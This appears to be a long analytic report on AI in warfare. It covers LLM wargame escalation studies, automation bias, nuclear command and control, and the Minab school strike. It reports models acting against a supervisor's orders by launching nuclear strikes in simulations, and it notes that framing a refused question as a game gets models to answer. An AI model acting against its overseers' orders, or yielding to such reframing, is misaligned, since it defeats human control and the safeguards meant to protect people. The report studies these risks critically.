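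Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its games, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. Strikes on civilian targets averaged 3.5 per game for Llama 3.1, 1.5 for GPT-4o, and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5.

Six countries taking three actions a day for 14 days could take 252 actions. A player who picked them at random would hit about 42 civilian targets, so even Llama 3.1 was clearly avoiding them most of the time. That would not be a legal defence, because the law does not permit even a few attacks on hospitals. But it suggests that the models had learned the rule and applied it unreliably, which may be harder to catch in a short test than not having learned it at all.

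The attacks also became deadlier for civilians as the games went on. Drinkall gave each strike on a civilian or mixed-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Each estimate comes from only three past attacks, so the absolute numbers mean little, but the upward trend appeared in all three models. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu where half the options were strikes may have encouraged violence, and no human officers played the game for comparison.

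### The same question, a different answer

An officer who asks a model the same question twice may get two different recommendations. In the nuclear benchmark, models gave the same answer to all five repeats of an escalation prompt only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some repeats and a non-nuclear option in others.

The first figure makes the models seem less consistent than they were. If a model gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time, five independent repeats would all match only about 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). Consistency varied by prompt, however. For about a third of the prompts, at least two of the five answers differed from the most common one, so a single answer was a poor guide to the model's usual answer. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of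 the eight models on escalation, but it chose nuclear use most often.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changed the models' decisions. In their own tests, Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

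Changing the country had a larger effect. Averaged over all the models, the share was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when it advised the United States in otherwise identical situations. Some of this difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines. In a small sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But an analyst who asks a model what North Korea will do next should know that naming the country makes a nuclear answer more likely, even when the details of the crisis are the same.

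The language of a question can affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models faced the same decision in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Two allies could therefore get different advice from the same model if they asked the same question in different languages.

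An AI referee adds another source of variation, because it can rule differently on the same action. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI judges rule twice on 378 actions from nine games on an unrelated subject, with the same dice rolls each time. When the judges could set the difficulty of each action freely, 14 to 16 per cent of the outcomes changed the second time, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when they had to start from a number in a rulebook. Rivera and colleagues used a model as their referee but set it to be as predictable as possible, which should have limited this variation. Payne's game used formulas rather than an AI referee.

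### Simple changes that lower escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could make a model less aggressive. They had Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model, play the Rivera game with the calm start ten times under each of several conditions.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
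| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Asked the model to weigh its goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, and lowering it makes unlikely words rarer. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 90 per cent chance of choosing one word next and a 10 per cent chance of choosing another. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities, giving 0.81 and 0.01. The program then rescales them to add up to one, so the chances become about 99 per cent and 1 per cent.

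A low temperature mainly removes a model's rare choices. This helps when the violent choices are the rare ones, as they apparently were for Mistral-7B. But if a model's most likely recommendation in a crisis is a blockade, lowering the temperature will make it recommend the blockade more often.

Telling the model about escalation had little effect, but asking it to write down ways to reduce the danger before it acted had a large one. Nuclear actions, which were already rare, fell to zero. The games still escalated, but the escalation score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1. Nobody tested the low temperature and the de-escalation prompt together.

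Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results weaken the argument that such models are bound to escalate. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one small model, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved any of their goals, so a player that gave in to every demand would score very well on this scale.

Models may respond differently to the same instructions. Lamparth and colleagues gave their simulated teams three presidential priorities: protecting American lives, limiting damage to the fleet, and avoiding escalation with China. GPT-4 did not fire on Chinese vessels more often with these instructions than without them, but GPT-3.5 did, perhaps because the first two priorities outweighed the third.

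The wording of a prompt can make a model more or less escalatory. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played a game about sovereignty over Greenland. Prompts that stressed coercion made all eight more escalatory, and prompts that stressed norms made them much less so. Escalation in the game meant steps well short of war, such as economic pressure or leaving an alliance. Whoever writes the prompt therefore has a good deal of influence over the advice, and a commander may see the recommendation without ever seeing the prompt.

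### From a game to a real crisis

One objection is that models may treat these games as fiction, in which a nuclear strike harms nobody. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and not mentioning a simulation, but the countries had names like Red and Purple, so a model could easily identify the scenario as a simulation. The language experiment gives the objection more support. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

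The games are therefore a poor guide to how a model would answer a direct question in a real emergency. That is less reassuring about military planning, because staff officers spend much of their time on exercises and hypothetical cases. A question about a real crisis can look just like one about an exercise, and an officer whose request is refused can say it is for a game.

Models also change faster than researchers can publish. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 are now only of historical interest, and Payne expected the models of early 2026 to be out of date soon. By October, Epstein was using Claude Opus 5 as a judge. Newer models do not necessarily behave better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models more recent than Rivera's. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's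 orders, and better reasoning did not eliminate the problem. One generation's scores are a poor guide to the next generation's behaviour, so an army would have to repeat the tests every time it changed or updated a model.

The most common objection to these simulations is that nobody intends to put a language model in charge. Payne writes, "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions", and Jensen and colleagues say they do not support it either. A simulation in which the model's choice takes effect at once leaves out the officers, lawyers and ministers who would normally stand between that choice and any action.

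Armed forces do want models as advisers, though. Drinkall lists American programmes that were under way by mid-2025. One of them, Thunderforge, is to use language models to draft operational plans and orders and to test them in automated wargames, with human oversight built in, starting with the commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for systems to help with planning and other military work. Contracts are better evidence of what an army intends than of what it does every day, but the false report about the Chinese ship came from an analyst who was already using a chatbot. (Scale AI, which leads the Thunderforge team, also helped to write the nuclear benchmark, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, although it published results that do not flatter the models.)

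If a model used as an adviser includes a nuclear threat among three options in a fifth of its answers, planners will see that option more often than they otherwise might, and it may come to seem routine. If two headquarters ask the same question and get opposite answers, each may believe it has the answer the model gives consistently. Staff could easily discover the inconsistency by repeating the question several times, but they may not think to do so.

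The simulations cannot show how much of this advice a human staff would follow, because in all the experiments described here, either the model's choice went straight into the game or the researchers only recorded it. In a more useful test, one group of officers would receive a model's recommendation during a crisis game, a second group would receive the same facts without it, and researchers would compare what the two groups ordered.

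## Human control over nuclear warning and launch decisions

A leader who believes that nuclear missiles are on the way may have ten minutes or less to decide whether to fire back. Kabba mentioned nuclear command and control in his speech, and several nuclear-armed governments have promised to keep people in charge of it. Most of these promises concern the final decision to launch, but leaders base that decision on warnings that computers have already processed. AI is more likely to be used in processing those warnings than in launching the missiles.

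### From satellite to launch order

The exact procedures are secret, but former American officials have described the main steps. The times below are rough and assume an attack by Russian land-based missiles, which take about 30 minutes to reach the United States.

| Step | What happens | Minutes after launch | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites see the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles later | 1 for satellites, 10 or more for radars | Tell a rocket from sunlight, a fire or a fault |
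| Warning centre | Duty officers compare the sensors and say how confident they are | 2 to 5 | Combine the reports and estimate whether an attack is under way |
| Leader | Officers brief the president by phone and present options | 5 to 20 | Draft or rank the options |
| Launch order | The president proves his or her identity, and crews receive and check a coded order | 20 to 25 | Route messages around damaged or jammed links |

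The US president alone decides whether to launch. Reaching and briefing the president uses some of the available time, leaving perhaps ten minutes for the decision. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could land within 15 minutes, leaving almost no time to decide.

This deadline is partly a choice, because it applies only if the president wants to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Submarines at sea would probably survive and could retaliate hours or days later.

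American nuclear forces already use AI for some of their work. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes their commander as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the mission and help to interpret "vast data streams". Those data could be missile warnings or routine maintenance records. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, also cites a 2021 report in which a US national commission on AI wrote that data usually passes from a sensor "through a series of humans" to a weapon, and predicted that AI would automate some of the stages in between. In past false alarms, people at those stages noticed the mistake.

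Sensor analysis looks like the easiest of these jobs to automate, because developers have many recordings of missile tests, space launches, fires and sunlight on clouds. But nobody has a recording of a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to simulate one, and they could not be sure how well the program would recognise a real attack. Threat assessment is harder to automate because it includes judging what an enemy intends. Automating planning carries a less obvious risk. If a program drafts three options and a president has ten minutes to choose, the president is unlikely to think of a fourth.

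### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the warning centre in Colorado, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from an exercise scenario that had somehow got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, missile crews received a preliminary warning, and the president's emergency command aircraft departed without him. Meanwhile, duty officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites. None had detected a missile, and the alarm ended after about six minutes.

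In the early hours of 3 June 1980, displays at the bomber and missile headquarters in Nebraska showed two missiles approaching, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a faulty chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, in a communications computer. The computer constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Officers grew suspicious because the totals changed erratically and differed between command posts. Displays at the warning centre in Colorado, the supposed source of the reports, showed no attack. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

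Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that one of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. A military aide phoned Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 220 missiles, and then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone Carter when a third call came to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. (Gates dated this to November 1979, but the hour fits June 1980 better.)

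In both years, people checked the alarm against a separate source of information, which took no unusual courage or insight. A well-designed program could make the same comparison, perhaps faster, but it would need sources unaffected by the original fault.

### Petrov's decision in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the alarm. Petrov said he phoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false before he could be certain that it was. Keating, however, describes him as choosing not to alert them.

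Petrov had several reasons for judging the warning false. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Operators watching the satellite's pictures could not see any rockets, although the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Ground radars could not confirm or rule out an attack for several more minutes, and they then detected no missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

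Petrov's check differed from the American ones because he had to judge before the best independent evidence arrived. He relied on his knowledge of how the warning system could fail and on his belief that a real war would start with many missiles. That belief was sensible but could have been wrong, since an attacker might fire a few missiles first to disable command posts.

Petrov's case is a weaker argument for trusting people in general than his fame suggests. He thought it mattered who was on duty. He said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. It is also uncertain how close the world came to war that night, because Petrov could not launch anything and the commanders above him might well have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them.

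All of these cases occurred in peacetime, so the officers had good reason to doubt a sudden attack. The crew of the *Vincennes* were already in a battle, and they misread correct information from their computer. People seem to be good at catching false alarms when they have a separate source to consult, a few minutes to consult it and some reason for doubt, but a serious crisis could remove all three.

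The checks caught the false alarms in 1979, on two days in June 1980, and in 1983, but four successes are too few to show that the checks were reliable. If they failed one time in four, they would still have about a 32 per cent chance of catching all four false alarms (0.75⁴).

### How small risks add up

Suppose warning systems produce one serious false alarm a year, and the checks on such alarms fail 1 per cent of the time. The checks fail when a false alarm is reported to a leader as a real attack, even if no launch follows.

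- Expected failures per year: 1 × 0.01 = 0.01
- Expected failures in 50 years: 50 × 0.01 = 0.5
- Chance of at least one failure in 50 years: 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39, or about 39 per cent

Both inputs are invented. The first is not absurd, because American senators who investigated the system in 1980 counted about 150 false alarms in 18 months that needed evaluation, and a handful of these led commanders to raise the alert. But that was an unusually bad period, and there is no comparable public figure for today. The second input, how often the checks fail, is little more than a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. The chance over 50 years is about 5 per cent if the checks fail 0.1 per cent of the time, and about 92 per cent if they fail 5 per cent of the time.

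The formula also assumes that alarms arrive at a steady average rate, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that the checks work equally well every time. The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose that checks fail 10 per cent of the time in a crisis and 0.5 per cent of the time otherwise, and that one alarm in 20 comes during a crisis. The average failure rate is still about 1 per cent, but about half of the failures come from alarms in a crisis. A warning centre with an excellent peacetime record could therefore still have unreliable checks in a crisis.

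### What governments have promised

Official promises of human control cover different parts of the chain from warning to launch. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar pledge that year. The word "informing" seems to include the warning centre as well as the president, but none of the three countries has explained what a person in the warning centre must be able to see or do.

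On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's first such statement with the United States. It covers only the decision itself, so a leader who ordered a launch because a program had reported an attack would still have complied. The statement is a political commitment with no means of verification, and neither president defined human control. A month later, UN Secretary-General Guterres went further, telling the Security Council that states must avoid integrating AI with nuclear weapons "at all costs".

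The US Congress put the principle into law in December 2024, in its annual defence act. The act made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. That protects the last step in the table, after the president has decided, but barely covers the earlier steps. The statement of policy is also weaker than the prohibition that members of Congress proposed in 2023. Their bill, which did not become law, would have barred spending on systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

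According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of the launch decision. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons.

### The General Assembly resolution and its opponents

Mexico tried to turn these separate statements into a common standard in 2025. The resulting UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell others how they carry out those policies. It also lists shorter response times, hallucinations and automation bias as dangers. The resolution is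 not legally binding, and Mexico stressed that it would cost nothing and create no new body.

The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025) report in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina and Burundi voted against it. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. China, India and Pakistan were not among the eight opponents in the committee, so they apparently abstained there.

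Russia gave its reasons before the committee vote, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said that nuclear-armed states should discuss such sensitive matters mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. He also called the initiative premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. The second objection has some merit, since a promise of human control means little if each government can define the term itself. But the promises that nuclear-armed states have already made have the same weakness, and agreeing on perfect definitions could take decades.

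The opposition of Britain, France and the United States is more surprising, because the preamble quotes their own policies or statements with apparent approval. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, covers the committee's nuclear resolutions together and stresses an incremental approach to disarmament. Mexico's resolution goes further than the three states' pledge, which covers actions critical to a decision. It applies to entire command systems and asks governments to describe how they control them. A nuclear-armed state might not want to describe its command system even if it did not intend to automate anything.

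Some countries without nuclear weapons also had doubts. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained because the text needed a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the wording might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. It also wanted more detail on what human control requires in nuclear systems. Egypt complained that Mexico had weakened the text to win over the nuclear-armed states and that they had rejected it anyway.

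The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls the resolution a cautious step, limited by rivalry between the major powers and by the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without. At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

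### The case for an automated response

Nuclear deterrence works only if an enemy expects retaliation. An enemy whose missiles could kill a country's leaders or cut their communications before they gave an order might be tempted to strike first. In 2019 the American defence academics Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that faster and stealthier missiles were making such a strike possible. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct a response that the president had chosen beforehand. On this view people would still make the decision, but calmly and in advance instead of in six minutes.

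The Soviet Union had built something similar. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was meant to guarantee retaliation if a surprise attack killed the leadership. According to former Soviet officers, it worked roughly like this:

1. Senior commanders switched it on in a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shocks and radiation.
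3. The system checked whether communications with the military leadership still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the leadership was silent, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a protected bunker.
5. If the crew went ahead, special rockets would take off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but officers say the military rejected it. The system was therefore largely automated but kept people in the final step. A Russian general said in 2011 that it was still in service, and how it works now is secret.

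The best argument for Perimeter is that it could make leaders more patient. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether any missiles land instead of firing on the first warning. That would have helped with every false alarm described above. It also explains why the Soviet Union might have found the system useful even though it could not deter anyone while it was secret.

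The benefit depends on the system waiting for explosions before it fires. A system that fired on warning alone, as the faster American proposal might have to, would turn a sensor error into a nuclear attack. Even a system that waits could mistake a nuclear accident for a war if communications failed at the same time. Decisions made in advance also leave out whatever the planners did not foresee, such as a limited attack that the enemy has already apologised for. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike has less need for automation. It needs reliable ways to pass on authority and orders after an attack, and people can do much of that, though more slowly.

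### A person who sees only what the machine passes on

Keeping a person at the last step does not help much if AI has selected and interpreted everything that person sees. The president in the table never looks at a radar screen. If a program merges satellite, radar and intelligence reports into a single estimate of "94 per cent likely to be an attack", the warning officers may not know which sensors disagreed. Kimball warns that the speed of AI could endanger human oversight of both a nuclear decision and the plans behind it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) cites experts who fear that false data could "poison" nuclear decision-making.

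Nuclear warnings have depended on computers since long before modern AI, and Petrov also saw a processed result with a reliability rating attached. But he could ask colleagues who were looking at the pictures, and the Americans could telephone the radar sites. Those separate sources mattered more than the presence of a person.

The earlier calculation shows how much could depend on them. Suppose that the 1 per cent failure rate comes from two independent checks, each of which misses one false alarm in ten (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). A new AI system then feeds both checks, so that when one misses an error the other does too, and the failure rate rises to 10 per cent. If the new system also cuts serious false alarms from one a year to one every ten years, the expected number of failures stays at 0.01 a year. An air force that saw nine-tenths of its false alarms disappear could easily conclude, wrongly,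 that the risk had fallen too.

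## Why a human reviewer may miss the machine's error

In 1979 and 1980, American officers identified false missile alarms by checking with separate radar and satellite sites. But an officer reviewing targets proposed by software may have only the software's own file to check them against.

The reviewing officer can make two opposite mistakes. One is automation bias, which means trusting what a machine reports or overlooking what it fails to flag. For example, a reviewer may approve a strike on a "missile launcher" when the picture plainly shows a crane, or stop looking for ambulances because the software has not marked any. The other is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement. Armies tend to worry more about automation bias, but a radar operator who dismisses a correct warning can get a ship sunk.

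### Experiments with aircraft pictures

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. (A journal published the final version in 2024.) The experiment went like this:

1. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures.
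2. They then judged ten more pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the features partly or completely hidden.
3. After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, whether it had had extensive testing and training or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.
4. Participants kept their answer or changed it.

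Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI program, people who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

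But the curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures how much people relied on the AI and only indirectly whether they relied too much. The drop at the upper end is also based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

People also changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often when the pictures were harder. The difference is small, but it suggests that reviewers may rely on a machine most when they are least able to check it.

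Members of the public do not approve air strikes, so Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

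Both figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals apparently include trials in which the AI was right. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues cautiously credit military education. Their own analysis supports that caution, because participants' background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets were also volunteers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had made people more familiar with AI's mistakes. The test could not detect errors of omission, because the AI always offered an opinion before participants could revise their answers.

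The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, and relying on such descriptions would be sensible in an army whose test reports are honest. But a supplier could exploit the same habit by exaggerating a product's testing.

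### Rejecting correct advice

The opposite mistake, rejecting correct AI advice, looks much more common in the published results. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did this in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent.

These figures are probably far too high. The cadets had 516 trials with an AI adviser, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. The study counts 229 rejections, which would be nearly 90 per cent of those 258. Yet the cadets had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, without help, so most of the 229 were probably trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

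If the cadets did as well in the scored rounds as in practice, they would have disagreed with correct advice about 59 times and kept their own wrong answer in about 30 of those cases. This is only a rough estimate, but rejecting good advice half the time when they disagreed with it would be a serious fault, and training that only taught officers to distrust machines could make it worse.

Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as a real case of a crew rejecting what the ship's computer correctly showed. But the mistaken F-14 label had also come from the ship's equipment, so the crew trusted one machine reading and ignored another. Telling the crew to trust the machine more, or less, would not have helped them decide which reading to believe.

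### The arithmetic of review

Participants in these experiments judged ten pictures, but a targeting staff in a large war may have hundreds of cases waiting. Software lets a small staff produce far more of these cases. The American military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines data from drones, satellites and other sources and helps pick out targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

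Suppose that 20 people have to review 1,000 proposed targets in 24 hours.

- Total working time: 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes
- Time for each target: 28,800 ÷ 1,000 = 28.8 minutes

This assumes that the reviewers never sleep or eat. If they work 12-hour shifts, the time per target falls to 14.4 minutes, and if two people have to check every target, each has about 7 minutes.

Suppose also that 10 per cent of the proposed targets are wrong and the reviewers catch half of these.

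- Wrong targets proposed: 1,000 × 0.10 = 100
- Wrong targets caught: 100 × 0.5 = 50
- Wrong targets remaining: 50

Even if the reviewers approve every correct target, about one strike in 19 will hit something it should not. If they instead reject a tenth of the correct targets, the air force loses 90 legitimate strikes. A commander will probably notice 90 missing strikes before learning about 50 wrong ones, which puts pressure on reviewers to approve more.

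Better software makes fewer errors, but it can also make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose that better software cuts the error rate to 2 per cent, and that reviewers who now rarely see a mistake catch only one in five. Then 16 wrong targets remain out of 1,000, down from 50. But if the army uses the software to propose 3,000 targets, 48 wrong ones remain, almost as many as before.

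These figures are invented, except for the size of the staff. The calculation assumes that a reviewer with more time would catch more errors, which is true only if the reviewer can find evidence that the software did not have or use.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes the morning. At about 9:40 the staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Some children were still waiting for their parents when missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound.

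The main facts about the site do not depend on anonymous officials. Satellite pictures show that a wall had separated the school from the Revolutionary Guard naval base years earlier. Air Force Times reports that the school was less than 100 yards from the base, had its own website and was active on social media. Video of the attack and photographs of missile parts suggest that the missiles were American Tomahawks, although Michigan Public (2026) notes that Iranian state media released both.

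The number of dead is less certain. Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 people by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to the Associated Press, but CNN says they reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175 people had died, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The Airwars count is the best documented because it is based on individual names, but Iran restricted foreign reporters and shut down the internet on the first day of the war.

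President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us," but he later said old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible. Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Accounts of what went wrong therefore come mostly from unnamed officials, who may want to protect themselves or their agencies.

These accounts agree that the target record was out of date. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. An American official told the Associated Press that the people developing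 targets did not know the building was a school.

Target vetting was another chance to catch the error. In this optional step of American procedure, staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out. Vetting might also have missed the school. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers who had only outdated information and did not compare old satellite pictures with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

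Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that databases contained warnings that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. This is consistent with the official's statement to the Associated Press, because a warning that a record is old does not show that the building is now a school. But if the account is right, the commanders had a reason to look again and chose not to, and adding reviewers below them would not have fixed that.

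The military's lists of places it must not strike were out of date too. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, told the Associated Press that this was well known. He said work on updating the lists stopped when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the centre's staff.

### What part did Maven play?

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. The Decoder reports that the system, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report shows that Maven suggested the school as a target.

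Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) says Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence and old satellite images. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's sources blamed people. An early analysis in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude was apparently not decisive in choosing the target.

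These statements conflict less than they seem to. If Maven displayed an old database entry as recorded, as a naval building, the software worked as designed and still helped put a school on the target list. It may also have made the mistake harder to catch by producing so many other targets that needed checking the same day.

Automation bias is therefore at best a partial explanation. A reviewer can resist a machine's answer only by knowing something that contradicts it, and if the reports are right, the evidence about the school was in places that reviewers did not look: a separate intelligence tool, newer satellite pictures and the open internet. A quick search for the school's website might have helped them more than rereading the target file at length.

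The military may also have been slow to learn from the strike. Cohen's sources said a standard review by the Defense Intelligence Agency had not begun by early July, and that Central Command, which ran the war, had restricted access to what investigators learned from interviews. Another official said the separate investigation was meant to replace the standard review. Staff choosing the next targets cannot correct a weakness if nobody has explained it to them.

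### Lavender and the pressure to approve

A reviewer may also see that the target is uncertain and approve it anyway because orders allow it. This is one way to read the dispute about Lavender, an Israeli system used during the war in Gaza.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham cited six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that the army's AI system Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They also said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed an officer could approve 180 people an hour, about 18 of them wrongly if the reported error rate is right.

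The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim about seconds was "likely incorrect". In their view, the way the army used Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required.

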